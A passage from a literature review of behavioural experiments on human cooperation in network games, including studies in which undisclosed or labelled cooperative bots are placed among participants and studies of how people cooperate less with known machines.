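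Traulsen and colleagues also fitted a version of the Fermi rule, in which a player considers the best-earning neighbour who made the opposite choice. With payoffs in euros, the fitted selection strength was about 1.2. At that value, a player copies a neighbour who earned one euro more 77 times in 100, and one who earned one euro less 23 times in 100. If payoffs are divided by the net gain from mutual cooperation, as in the models, the fitted strength becomes about 0.24. Si and colleagues normally used a strength of 10, and their bots did harm only at strengths of about 1 or more. The fitted value therefore gives some reason to doubt that the harm in their simulations would occur among people. It is only a rough guide, because the fit treats every change of choice as a response to earnings.

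In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) tested more directly whether people copy others. They had 144 participants play 50 rounds on 4 by 4 grids with fixed neighbours. Of these, 80 saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, while 64 saw only the choices. Cooperation fell from about half to between 30 and 40 per cent in both treatments.

When a neighbour had earned much more by doing the opposite, participants who could see the neighbour's earnings were more likely to switch than those who could not, and the effect grew with the gap in earnings. Since high earners were usually defectors, seeing earnings made people slightly less cooperative. Grujić and Lenaerts note that participants may have reacted emotionally to the gap rather than deliberately copied success. Either way, the copying models probably fit better where people can see one another's earnings.

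### Moody conditional cooperation

The number of cooperating neighbours predicts people's choices better than earnings do, but only when combined with their own last move. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues found that students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate next, and slightly less likely if more neighbours had cooperated. They called this "moody" conditional cooperation because it depends on whether the person is in a cooperative or defecting mood.

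In the final part of the experiment, students who had just cooperated were more likely than not to cooperate again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Of the 169 students, 91 followed this pattern, 69 defected always or most of the time, and 9 cooperated always or most of the time. A simulation with this mix of types reproduced the overall level of cooperation and the spread of earnings.

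Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both networks, and the differences in earnings that participants saw did not predict their choices. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* covers three experiments on grids. It reports support for moody conditional cooperation in all three, but no significant evidence for the best-earner rule or for rules that compare a player with one neighbour.

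If people do follow this rule, that would help explain why the grid did not increase cooperation. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) describes simulations with a mix of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators. In these simulations, cooperation reached the same level on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

It is less clear why people behave this way. One possible reason is reciprocity, since rewarding cooperative neighbours makes sense if they will still be there in the next round. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues did find that the pattern changed when neighbours were new each time. But Grujić, Röhl and colleagues found the same pattern in fixed and reshuffled groups, even though people in the reshuffled groups could not reciprocate.

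*Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* offers another explanation, in which people repeat whatever has earned them a satisfactory payoff. Someone who cooperates among cooperators earns a good payoff and keeps cooperating, while someone who defects among them earns even more and keeps defecting. This would produce both halves of the pattern without any copying or deliberate reciprocity.

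### What this could mean for a bot's neighbours

We have to infer how a cooperative bot would affect such people. Its low earnings should matter less than they do in the simulations, because people respond mainly to what their neighbours do. People who already cooperate should be more likely to continue beside a bot, but a defector beside a bot earns more and has little reason to change. Bots should therefore be better at preserving cooperation from the start than at restoring it after it has collapsed.

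In Grujić and Lenaerts' data, each additional cooperating neighbour raised a person's chance of cooperating in the next round by 2.7 percentage points, while having just cooperated raised it by 35 points. The table applies these two estimates round after round to give a rough idea of the size of the effect for people who have four neighbours and can see their earnings.

| Bots among a person's four neighbours | Long-run cooperation among people |
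|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 4 | 44% |

The figure without bots agrees with the experiment. The other figures suggest that bots would help only a little, even if they surrounded everyone. The calculation includes people's effect on one another. This is reasonable because, according to Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, earlier experiments had clearly shown cooperation spreading from person to person.

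The real effect could be smaller because people who defect risk losing a human neighbour's cooperation, but not that of a bot that cooperates unconditionally. It could also be larger if bots prevent disappointment in the early rounds, which Grujić, Fosco and colleagues consider an important way to support cooperation.

### When a fixed network does help

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argue that most earlier experiments found no benefit from fixed neighbours because the payoffs were too unfavourable. In the theory of Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, a network favours cooperation only if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is larger than the number of neighbours k. The experiment by Traulsen and colleagues fell short of this, with a ratio of 3 and four neighbours. So did the one by Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, with eight neighbours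 and an equivalent ratio of 5.67, which comes from a generalised version of the condition because their payoffs can't be split into a benefit and a cost.

To test this, Rand and colleagues arranged people in a ring, each connected to the nearest one, two or three people on either side. They began with 109 Yale students, who each had two neighbours and played at a ratio of 6 (r = 0.2). Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when they were reshuffled.

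They then recruited 1,163 people online for 15-round games with benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) of 2, 4 and 6 and with two, four and six neighbours (k). Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game in the three combinations where b/c was larger than k. In the other six combinations, taken together, it kept falling. Cooperators clustered only when b/c was larger than k, and in those games defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators. When neighbours were reshuffled, cooperation declined again.

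People also switched less when conditions favoured cooperation. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators turned to defection 5 per cent of the time if b/c was larger than k, and 14 per cent if it was not. The 28 per cent that Traulsen and colleagues measured may therefore be high partly because cooperation was unlikely to last in their game.

But in two of the grid experiments, cooperation declined even though the condition held.

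| Experiment | Benefit-to-cost ratio or equivalent | Neighbours | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | Fell from 70% |
| Grujić, Fosco and colleagues | 5.67 | 8 | Fell from over 50% to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (grid) | 5.67 | 4 | Fell from about 60% to 30% |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 5 | 4 | Fell from about 50% to 30–40% |
| Rand and colleagues (students) | 6 | 2 | Stayed high |
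| Rand and colleagues (online) | 4 or 6 | 2 | Levelled off |
| Rand and colleagues (online) | 6 | 4 | Levelled off |

Rand and colleagues point out that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, and suggest that high-school students may experiment more than older participants. Grujić and Lenaerts chose their payoffs to meet the condition and expected 45 to 60 per cent cooperation. They observed much less and conclude that the condition may need revision.

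Their result may be less of a contradiction than it seems. Random switching raises the ratio that cooperation needs, and Rand and colleagues calculate that with four neighbours and 5 per cent switching, it has to be above 4.99. A ratio of 5 barely exceeds this, so slightly more switching would make cooperation fail. The shape of the network may also matter. Two adjacent people share two neighbours in a ring where everyone has four, but none on a four-neighbour grid, and shared neighbours may help clusters hold together.

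The result with a ratio of 6 and four neighbours is the most relevant of these to the bot models. It corresponds to r = 0.2 on Shi and colleagues' grid. People in that condition sustained some cooperation without bots, as the simulated players did at moderate densities, but the evidence comes from just four online sessions on a ring.

Rand and colleagues also suggest an explanation for the condition that doesn't involve copying. A cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours and receives b from each one who cooperates, so if b is larger than kc, one cooperating neighbour is enough for a positive payoff. With four neighbours, one of whom cooperates, a cooperator earns 1 − 3r, which is 0.4 at r = 0.2 but −0.2 at r = 0.4.

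A cooperative bot could be that one neighbour. At r = 0.2, a person beside one bot would not lose by cooperating, whatever the other three neighbours did, while at r = 0.4 it would take two bots to guarantee this. If people cooperated whenever they didn't lose by it, a few well-placed bots could raise cooperation a lot. However, one cooperating neighbour was also enough to break even in Grujić and Lenaerts' experiment, and the small effect of each additional cooperator there suggests that most people want more than to break even.

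### People who can move

The bots in Shi and colleagues' model help largely by keeping players moving, so it matters how people behave when they can move. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) studied this in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* with 80 students in four sessions of 20. Each session used an 8 by 8 grid, which gives a density of 0.31. Each student played against everyone on the eight surrounding sites. In each round, students chose whether to cooperate and then whether to step to an adjacent empty site.

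Two cooperators earned 6 points each, and two defectors earned 2 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 8 and the cooperator nothing. These payoffs correspond to a temptation of r = 0.5 with 2 points added to every payoff. On a full grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the extra points would make no difference. Here the number of neighbours varied, so people got 2 extra points for each neighbour they had, whether that neighbour cooperated or defected. As a result, two defectors gained by standing together, and a cooperator lost nothing by staying next to a defector.

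Cooperation fell from about 40 per cent to about 20 per cent, much as it had in experiments without movement. Small clusters of cooperators sometimes formed but lasted only a few rounds. Defectors exploited the people at the edges, who then left or started defecting. Cooperators moved somewhat more often than defectors, and both moved less when they had more cooperating neighbours. Many participants also followed the moody pattern when choosing whether to cooperate.

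Antonioni and colleagues think movement failed to help because people could not choose their neighbours one at a time. A cooperator who walks away from a defector also leaves any cooperators nearby. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) let participants cut and form individual links. Participants preferred to break links with defectors and form links with cooperators. Cooperation stayed high when they could change their links often, but not when they rarely could.

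The grid experiment does not contradict Shi and colleagues' simulations, because r = 0.5 is well above the limit of 1/3 in their model. A similar experiment at r = 0.2 would better test the conditions under which the bots had the largest effect in the simulations.

The experiment casts doubt on two assumptions about movement. The simulated players know what they would earn on each adjacent site, whereas the students could not see who was beyond the sites next to them and often had to guess. Without bots, the simulated players also stop moving at r = 0.2, but 10 to 20 per cent of the students were still moving in each round at the end of the experiment. If people keep moving on their own, bots that take random steps add less.

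## Experiments that place cooperative bots among people

Several research groups have tested cooperative bots on people by having a computer play some of the positions in an experiment, usually without telling the participants. The effects in these experiments range from none to a doubling of cooperation. Experiments without bots suggest that the gain should be modest.

### Partners who always cooperate

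In *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, Shen, He and colleagues (2024) recruited 964 undergraduates in Kunming, China, to play the prisoner's dilemma without a grid. The students played at separate computers against a new anonymous partner in each round. Nobody met the same participant twice, so every game was one-shot.

Two cooperators earned 2 units each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator lost 2. Dividing these payoffs by 2 gives 1, 0, 2 and −1, so the temptation was r = 1. This is three times the limit of 1/3 below which bots worked well in the model of Shi and colleagues. Cooperating cost a participant 2 units, worth 1 yuan, whatever the partner did.

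In the main comparison, 122 students played three versions of the game, each for two blocks of 15 rounds. In one version, they played only with each other. In the other two, every partner was a bot that always cooperated. The screen gave no hint of this in one of the bot versions, and in the other it described the partner as a player who always cooperates, without saying it was a bot. A separate group of 120 students played one block of 15 rounds in which the screen described the partner as a bot that always cooperates and cannot receive any money.

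Shen and colleagues repeated all of this with 242 other students and a harder game, with payoffs of 1, 0, 3 and −2 (r = 2).

| Who the partners were | First round (r = 1) | Last round (r = 1) | Average (r = 1) | Average (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other participants | 27% | 10% | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Bots, participants not told | 22% | 31% | 31.3% | 24.2% |
| Bots, described as players who always cooperate | 30% | 33% | 32.8% | 27.2% |
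| Bots, described as bots that gain nothing | 18% | 18% | 17.3% | 11.0% |

The bots more than doubled cooperation as long as participants did not know they were playing bots. At r = 1, cooperation did not differ significantly in the first rounds. It then fell among people who played each other and rose slightly among those who played undisclosed bots, so participants seem to have responded to the cooperation they experienced. Even so, participants defected against the undisclosed bots in more than two thirds of rounds.

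Neither copying rule from the simulations predicts this pattern. The screen showed both payoffs after each round, so a participant who defected against a bot earned 4 and saw the bot lose 2. Under the best-earner rule, this participant would never switch, and cooperation would stay at its first-round level. The Fermi rule predicts too much cooperation if selection is as weak as Traulsen and colleagues estimated from their own participants, about 0.24 in comparable units. A defector would then copy the bot about one time in three, and nearly everyone would be cooperating by the last round.

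Shen and colleagues designed the experiment to find out why people cooperate in such games. If people cooperate out of concern for others and defect only because they fear being exploited, nearly all of them should cooperate with a partner who is certain to cooperate. If they cooperate because they misunderstand the game, the partner's behaviour should not affect their choices. The results fit neither explanation well.

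Cooperation dropped by about half when the screen revealed that the partner was a bot with nothing to gain. Participants learned both that the partner was a machine and that nobody would receive what they gave up, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two facts. Separating them requires tests that vary only the machine label.

### Who responded to the bots

At the end of each session, participants answered six questions about how they would divide points between themselves and someone else. Shen and colleagues used the answers to classify each participant as individualistic, prosocial or competitive, counting the few altruistic participants as prosocial. Competitive participants did not respond significantly to the bots. The table gives average cooperation at r = 1 for the other two groups.

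| | Other participants | Undisclosed bots | "Always cooperates" | "Bot that gains nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualistic | 8.4% | 17.1% | 17.0% | 11.9% |
| Prosocial | 19.1% | 44.7% | 48.1% | 28.0% |

When participants did not know that their partners were bots, cooperation rose by 26 to 29 percentage points among prosocial participants and by about 9 points among individualistic ones. The same bot could therefore have very different effects in different communities.

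Prosocial participants still defected against the bots about half the time. With the undisclosed bots, prosocial participants typically earned about 3.1 units per round and individualistic participants earned 3.9, close to the maximum of 4.

The last column is harder to interpret than the others because participants in that group divided points with a bot that would not receive its share, while everyone else divided them with another person. The bot group's more selfish answers may reflect the question rather than their character, and "prosocial" does not mean quite the same thing in the two groups.

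### When only some partners are bots

A bot share of 100 per cent has little practical use, because no two people ever meet. Shen and colleagues therefore had another 480 students play at r = 1 with a 25, 35, 50 or 75 per cent chance of meeting a bot in each round. Each student played one block of 15 rounds without being told about the bots and another in which they were told on screen whenever they met a partner who always cooperates.

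| Chance of meeting a bot | Cooperation, bots undisclosed | Cooperation with announced bots | Cooperation with people when bots are announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.0% | 27.6% | 13.3% |
| 35% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 17.3% | 24.0% | 17.2% |
| 75% | 20.7% | 25.2% | 19.1% |

Cooperation was 14.3 per cent among people who met only each other. Undisclosed bots lowered it significantly at a 25 per cent chance, made no clear difference at 35 per cent, and raised it at 50 per cent and above. Announced bots raised average cooperation at every level. Shen and colleagues conclude that a minority of committed cooperators can promote cooperation, especially if others know about their commitment.

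The last column, however, shows that when the bots were announced, most of the extra cooperation went to them, and people cooperated with one another about as rarely as before. In the grid models, a player makes the same choice towards all its neighbours, so any cooperation that a bot prompts also benefits the player's other neighbours. Here people chose separately for each partner, so they could cooperate with a bot and still defect against other people.

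The comparison with 14.3 per cent may also overstate the bots' effect. That figure is an average over participants who played 90 rounds in all, and cooperation without bots fell as their session went on. It was about 21 per cent when the version without bots came first and about 14 per cent when it came second. The 480 students in the later sessions played only two blocks, so their cooperation without bots would probably have been between these values. If so, undisclosed bots bring no clear gain even when half of all partners are bots.

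Cooperation usually declined again once the bots were gone and participants returned to playing each other, although in one session it stayed at about 24 per cent throughout a block.

These results show how a person responds to a partner who cooperates, but not whether that response would spread through a network or help cooperators form clusters, because everyone got a new partner in every round.

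### Planted contributors on a network

Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, tested whether cooperation spreads among people with fixed neighbours. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and arranged 24 players at a time in a network where each had five neighbours. The networks ranged from four separate groups, in which all members were neighbours, to a random arrangement.

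In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to the contributor and gave 0.4 to each of the five neighbours, so the contributor lost 0.6 points and the neighbours gained 2 in total. Per neighbour, the cost was 0.12 and the benefit 0.4, equivalent to a temptation of about r = 0.43. The benefit-to-cost ratio of 3.3 is lower than the number of neighbours, so in theory the network should not sustain cooperation. Without bots, contributions did decline, in much the same way on all five networks.

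Suri and Watts then had bots play four of the 24 positions and contribute all 10 points in every round. They placed the bots so that nearly every participant had exactly one as a neighbour, and did not tell participants about them. Contributions rose on all five networks. On four of them, the 20 participants' total increase was larger than the total amount the four bots gave beyond an average participant's contribution. Participants on those networks therefore raised their contributions, on average, by more than a fifth of the extra amount each bot gave.

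Bots that contributed nothing lowered contributions on every network. Neither this effect nor that of cooperative bots was consistently larger where a bot's neighbours were also connected to each other. Connections among neighbours made their contributions more alike, whether those were high or low. This is evidence against the idea that clustering by itself protects cooperation among people.

To test whether the gain spread further, Suri and Watts ran 20 experiments with the four bots in two adjacent pairs. Some participants now had two bots as neighbours, while others were two steps away from the nearest bot. Those two steps away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had without bots. When the researchers repeated the experiment without bots, contributions were, if anything, slightly higher, so a general drop in generosity over the months of the study does not explain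 this result.

A small effect two steps from a bot could have gone unnoticed. If people pass on about a fifth of the increase in cooperation they see in one neighbour, someone that far away would pick up only about a twenty-fifth of the original increase along each path. But an effect that fades so quickly would be of little use to an operator who hopes a few bots will change a large network.

People with two bots as neighbours contributed more than people with none, but less than people with one. Suri and Watts suggest that people hold back when nobody else contributes and take advantage when others contribute a lot. They therefore recommend spreading the bots out so that as many people as possible have one nearby. By contrast, in Shi and colleagues' simulations with four neighbours per player, adding more bots helped at every density tested.

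The drop from one bot to two may not be general. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, cooperation with undisclosed bots kept rising as the bots became more common, up to 100 per cent. The comparison by Suri and Watts also relies on separate sets of experiments run weeks apart.

### Bots that cooperate and bots that change who meets whom

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) compared bots that only cooperate and bots that also help people change their neighbours. Their main experiment involved 896 people in 56 groups of 16, with eight groups in each of seven conditions. Participants started with an average of 4.4 human neighbours, and those in groups with bots also had one bot neighbour each.

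In each of 30 rounds, participants could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents, so r = 1. They had to treat all neighbours alike. After each round, the computer picked 5 per cent of all pairs of people at random and let one person in each pair make or break their link, knowing what the other had just done.

Without bots, cooperation fell from 65 to 36 per cent. Neither bots that always cooperated nor bots that played tit-for-tat materially changed this decline. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that a person would cooperate fell by about 13 per cent per round without bots and by 11 to 12 per cent with either type of bot.

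This result seems to contradict Suri and Watts, who also gave nearly everyone one cooperative neighbour out of about five and found a clear benefit. The experiments differ in length, in whether links could change and in what they measured. Suri and Watts measured the level of contributions, while Shirado and Christakis measured how fast cooperation declined. The temptation to defect was also more than twice as high in the experiment that found no benefit.

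| Experiment | Temptation | Share of a person's partners who are bots | Effect of undisclosed cooperative bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and Watts | 0.43 | 1 in 5 | People contribute more |
| Shirado and Christakis | 1 | About 1 in 5 | Cooperation declines much as before |
| Shen and colleagues | 1 | 1 in 4 | No gain, possibly a loss |
| Shen and colleagues | 1 | All | Cooperation more than doubles |

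At r = 1, bots did not raise cooperation in either of the two experiments that used a modest proportion of them. A similar proportion did raise cooperation in the experiment with a lower temptation. This is consistent with bots working better at low temptation, as in the simulations, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that. None of the experiments used a temptation as low as r = 0.2, where the bots in Shi and colleagues' model worked best.

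In *Human-machine social systems*, a review of research on mixed groups, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) conclude that hidden cooperative bots can raise cooperation on regular and random networks if they are well dispersed. Shirado and Christakis gave every participant a bot neighbour, so their bots were about as dispersed as possible, and dispersal alone is evidently not enough. Tsvetkova and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel in which participants knew that some players were artificial but not which ones. The bots' direct neighbours cooperated slightly more, but cooperation did not rise significantly across the network.

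The other three types of bot that Shirado and Christakis tested always cooperated too, but they also gave the person next to them an extra chance to make or break a link with someone else. The person could ignore the offer. The three types made the same number of offers and differed only in whom they picked.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
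| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A link change with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A chance to drop a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Only the bots that helped people drop defectors raised cooperation above its starting level, by 19 percentage points. These groups happened to start below the average for this comparison, which was about 68 per cent. Measured from that average, the gain is 11 percentage points, still much better than the usual decline.

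Dropping defectors helped in two ways. It raised the share of a person's neighbours who cooperated, and people were more likely to cooperate when that share was higher. It also left defectors with fewer people to exploit. Cooperators in these groups came to be linked mostly to each other. Over time they earned more than defectors, which happened in none of the other conditions shown here. Similar clustering protects cooperators in the simulations, but here people created it by choosing their neighbours.

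Offering people new links to cooperators had the opposite effect because the bots also made these offers to defectors. A defector who accepted gained another cooperator to exploit.

The results support part of the explanation for the bots' success in Shi and colleagues' model. In both the model and this experiment, bots that cooperate without changing who meets whom do little to raise cooperation, while separating defectors from cooperators raises it a great deal. The simulated bots also convert defectors by drawing them towards successful cooperators, whom the defectors then copy. The experiment casts doubt on whether this would work with people, because cooperation collapsed when its bots brought defectors and cooperators together.

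In eight more groups, Shirado and Christakis told participants which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. The bots that helped people drop defectors still worked. This may be because such an offer is useful to the person who receives it, whoever makes it, whereas a bot that only cooperates relies on people wanting to cooperate in return. They did not test whether knowing about the bots would change how people responded to the other types.

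### A single bot with several tactics

The main experiment used as many bots as people, but each had only one link. In a second experiment, with 128 new participants, Shirado and Christakis added a single bot with five links to each group of 16, a bot share of about 0.06.

The bot's behaviour depended on what it found around it:

- If a neighbour had defected, the bot dropped that neighbour and linked to a cooperator instead.
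- If a neighbour had cooperated but was linked to a defector, the bot offered the neighbour a chance to drop the defector.
- If a neighbour and everyone linked to that neighbour had cooperated, the bot offered an introduction to another cooperator.

Cooperation was significantly higher with this bot than in the groups without bots. By the later rounds, more than half of its offers were introductions to cooperators, a tactic that had failed when bots used it from the beginning. Introductions apparently do no harm once their recipients are cooperators surrounded by other cooperators. As the groups became more cooperative, the bot moved to the edge of the network, and people maintained the cooperation largely by themselves.

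The single bot shows that an operator may not need many bots if each one can influence who interacts with whom. But this bot is much more capable than the cooperative bots in the grid models. It needs data on what its neighbours' neighbours did, and the platform has to let people change their links.

### Random behaviour and getting stuck

Some of the link-changing bots picked people at random, and the rest targeted their offers. The random offers kept cooperation steady, which suggests that extra chances to change partners help even without guidance. These offers differ from the random steps of Shi and colleagues' bots because a person decided whether to accept each offer and could see how the other person had behaved.

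An earlier experiment by the same two researchers, which Tsvetkova and colleagues describe, is a closer parallel to the random steps. Groups of people had to coordinate their choices across a network, and bots that sometimes acted at random helped them solve the problem faster. These bots worked best in central positions and when solutions were hard to find. The bots also reduced conflicts between people who had no direct contact with a bot, even when participants knew they were dealing with machines.

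This is evidence that a little randomness can free a group of people from an arrangement that nobody can improve alone, much as it does for simulated players in a frozen state. But in a coordination problem, nobody is tempted to defect. Everyone wants to keep a solution once the group finds it, whereas in a social dilemma, a defector who reaches a cluster of cooperators wants to exploit them.

People could not move around a grid in any of these experiments with bots. Someone who can change links can drop one neighbour without losing the others, which is often impossible when moving on a grid. The success of the link-changing bots therefore doesn't show that wandering bots would work among people who move.

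### Cooperative bots in a competitive rating game

People may also influence each other without interacting directly, for example through product reviews. *Stigmergic influence of simple bots on human cooperation in digital environments* (Bassanetti, Cezera and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a game in which five players search the same table of 225 cells, each hiding a value from 0 to 99. In each of 20 rounds, each player opens three cells, earns their values and rates each cell with zero to five stars. A cell's colour shows everyone its share of all the stars given.

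Participants could help the others find valuable cells by rating honestly, or send them to poor cells with misleading ratings. Bassanetti and colleagues paid participants by rank, from 20 euros for the highest total score in a group of five down to 10 euros for the lowest three. An honest rating took no more work than a false one, but it could lower a participant's payment by helping others score higher.

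In the sessions with bots, 115 participants each played with four bots but believed they were playing with the other people in the room. Cooperative bots gave more stars to more valuable cells, and deceptive bots did the reverse. Both types imitated the ratings of real people from earlier experiments, so they were less consistent than the cooperative bots in the grid models. Another 70 participants played in groups of five, without bots.

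People scored highest with four cooperative bots, averaging 56 per cent of the maximum, compared with 40 per cent in groups without bots and 31 per cent with four deceptive bots. But Bassanetti and colleagues found that people gave misleading ratings more often when more of the bots were cooperative and fewer were deceptive. People who could rely on the others' ratings did well by using them and hiding their own discoveries. With many deceptive bots, more people gave honest or uninformative ratings, perhaps to keep track of good cells for their own use.

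Participants were about as honest with four cooperative bots as in groups made up entirely of people, with a similar mix of honest, uninformative and misleading raters. The deceptive bots did change people's honesty. However, the groups without bots played in a different laboratory and were younger on average, and most of the conditions with bots had only 10 to 15 participants, so small differences would not be reliable.

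People rated cells honestly most often when they played with another type of bot, designed to score as high as possible when playing with copies of itself. These bots gave stars only to cells worth more than 50 and kept returning to the best ones they had found. It is unclear why people responded so differently to them than to the ordinary cooperative bots, since both gave reliable information. The researchers used a statistical model based on the value and spread of the rated cells to explain people's behaviour in the other conditions, but it predicted their behaviour in this condition poorly.

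## Experiments in which people know the partner is a machine

In the spatial models, ordinary players cannot tell bots from anyone else, and most of the experiments with bots also hid which players were bots. On a real platform, people may recognise the bots, or the law may require the operator to label them. People often cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine than with one they believe is human, a difference researchers call the machine penalty.

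People may cooperate less with a bot because they know it is a machine, or because it plays differently from a person. To measure the effect of that knowledge alone, an experiment has to change what people believe about their partner without changing how the partner behaves.

### What a label costs

In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people recruited online each play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner, either a person or a bot. They told about half of the participants the truth about which kind of partner they had and told the rest the opposite.

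The bot, which did not always cooperate, ran a learning algorithm called S++ that rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes long runs of defection. People cooperated 46 per cent of the time with bots and 41 per cent with other people. Cooperation between people declined over the 50 rounds, while cooperation with bots stayed steady.

People cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot. Bots did better than real people when they passed as human, but lost this advantage when they were disclosed. Disclosed bots caught up late in the game only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

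The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did by the second and third rounds, even between partners who had behaved identically. Further experience did not remove the gap. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this advice barely changed how they behaved.

Disclosure also made the bot less likely to try for mutual cooperation, because people defected against it more and it learned to expect lower payoffs. A bot that always cooperates would not react this way, but it also could not punish defection, which is one of the ways S++ kept people cooperating.

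### Do people expect machines to defect?

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to defect, or because they expect machines to cooperate and take advantage of them. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested these two explanations in nine experiments with American participants. Most of the games were one-shot, and the partner was either a person or an AI agent that cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

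In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 70 points each and two defectors earned 30 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 100 and the cooperator earned nothing. The game has a temptation of r = 0.75, with 30 points added to every payoff. Forty-nine per cent of participants cooperated with a person and 36 per cent with the AI.

Participants' expectations differed much less. Fifty-nine per cent expected a person to cooperate and 52 per cent expected the AI to, which is not a significant difference. Among those who expected cooperation, 71 per cent cooperated with a person but only 54 per cent with the AI.

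The gap was larger in a trust game, where the second player chooses after seeing the first player cooperate. The second player can give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. When the first player was human, 75 per cent of second players chose the equal split, compared with 34 per cent when the first player was an AI. Someone who recognises a cooperative bot is in much the same position as the second player, because they know in advance that it will cooperate.

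In the stag hunt, where defecting against a cooperator lowers one's own payoff, cooperation with machines and with humans did not differ significantly. People cooperated less with machines when they could gain by doing so, but they did not seem to be trying to beat them.

In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) also found that people who expected their partner to cooperate were more likely to exploit an artificial agent than a human. But in their laboratory experiment, this lowered cooperation only when the same two players met repeatedly. In one-shot games, people cooperated as often with the agent as with a person.

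The two studies therefore disagree about one-shot games, but neither supports the idea that people mainly fear being exploited by machines. The first-round result of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues does not support it either, since people who expected a bot to defect would have had reason to cooperate less from the start.

### Less guilt about exploiting a machine

Karpus and colleagues designed another game to make exploitation unmistakable. One player takes a risk purely to benefit the other, who then decides whether to return the favour. When the favour came from a person, 43 per cent of participants returned it, compared with 22 per cent when it came from an AI. Those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty when their partner was an AI.

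Brain-imaging studies also suggest that people respond differently to machines than to other people. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* reports that a region involved in working out what others think was active when people played against a person, but not when they played against a machine that followed a known rule. Unfair offers from people also produced a stronger response in a region associated with negative emotions than unfair offers from machines did.

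If guilt matters, knowing that the partner is a machine should reduce cooperation less in places where people feel bad about exploiting machines. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared their behavior with that of the earlier American participants.

| Share who cooperated | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
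|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |

Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt, on a scale from 0 to 6, at 1.5 on average if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants felt about equally guilty in both cases, and rated their guilt towards the AI at 2.5.

The penalty may still exist in Japan, because the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a gap as small as the one it observed there. There is stronger evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, but it comes mainly from the trust game.

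The study also does not prove that guilt prevents exploitation. The researchers asked about guilt after the game and compared only people who had exploited their partner. People who would have felt the most guilt may have cooperated instead, so the comparison would leave them out.

### Nothing for the machine to lose

People may also cooperate less with a machine because nobody benefits when it earns money. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) looked at the instructions for 160 earlier experiments and found that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings.

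Their own experiment varied this with 1,198 people in the United States. Participants repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of which gave the participant more. In some versions of the game, the partner had first made a choice that helped or hurt the participant.

| Who received the partner's earnings | How often participants chose the more generous division |
|---|---|
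| The partner, a person | 29.9% |
| Another participant, through a machine | 24.3% |
| The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Participants were not told | 14.5% |
| The machine | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 9.4% |

Generosity was about 20 percentage points lower toward a machine whose earnings went to nobody than toward a human partner. When the machine earned money for a person, the gap was only about 6 points. Most of the drop in this experiment therefore came from the lack of a human beneficiary.

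People also reciprocated a machine's kind or unkind choices when a person received its earnings, but not when nobody did. Von Schenk and colleagues estimated that participants who were ahead would give up about £0.53 to raise a human partner's earnings by £1, about £0.31 to do the same for a machine whose earnings went to a person, and almost nothing for a machine whose earnings went to nobody.

When Shen and colleagues told participants that their partners were bots, the participants also knew that the bots could not receive any money. Knowing that no one would receive the partner's earnings may have reduced cooperation more than the word "bot" did.

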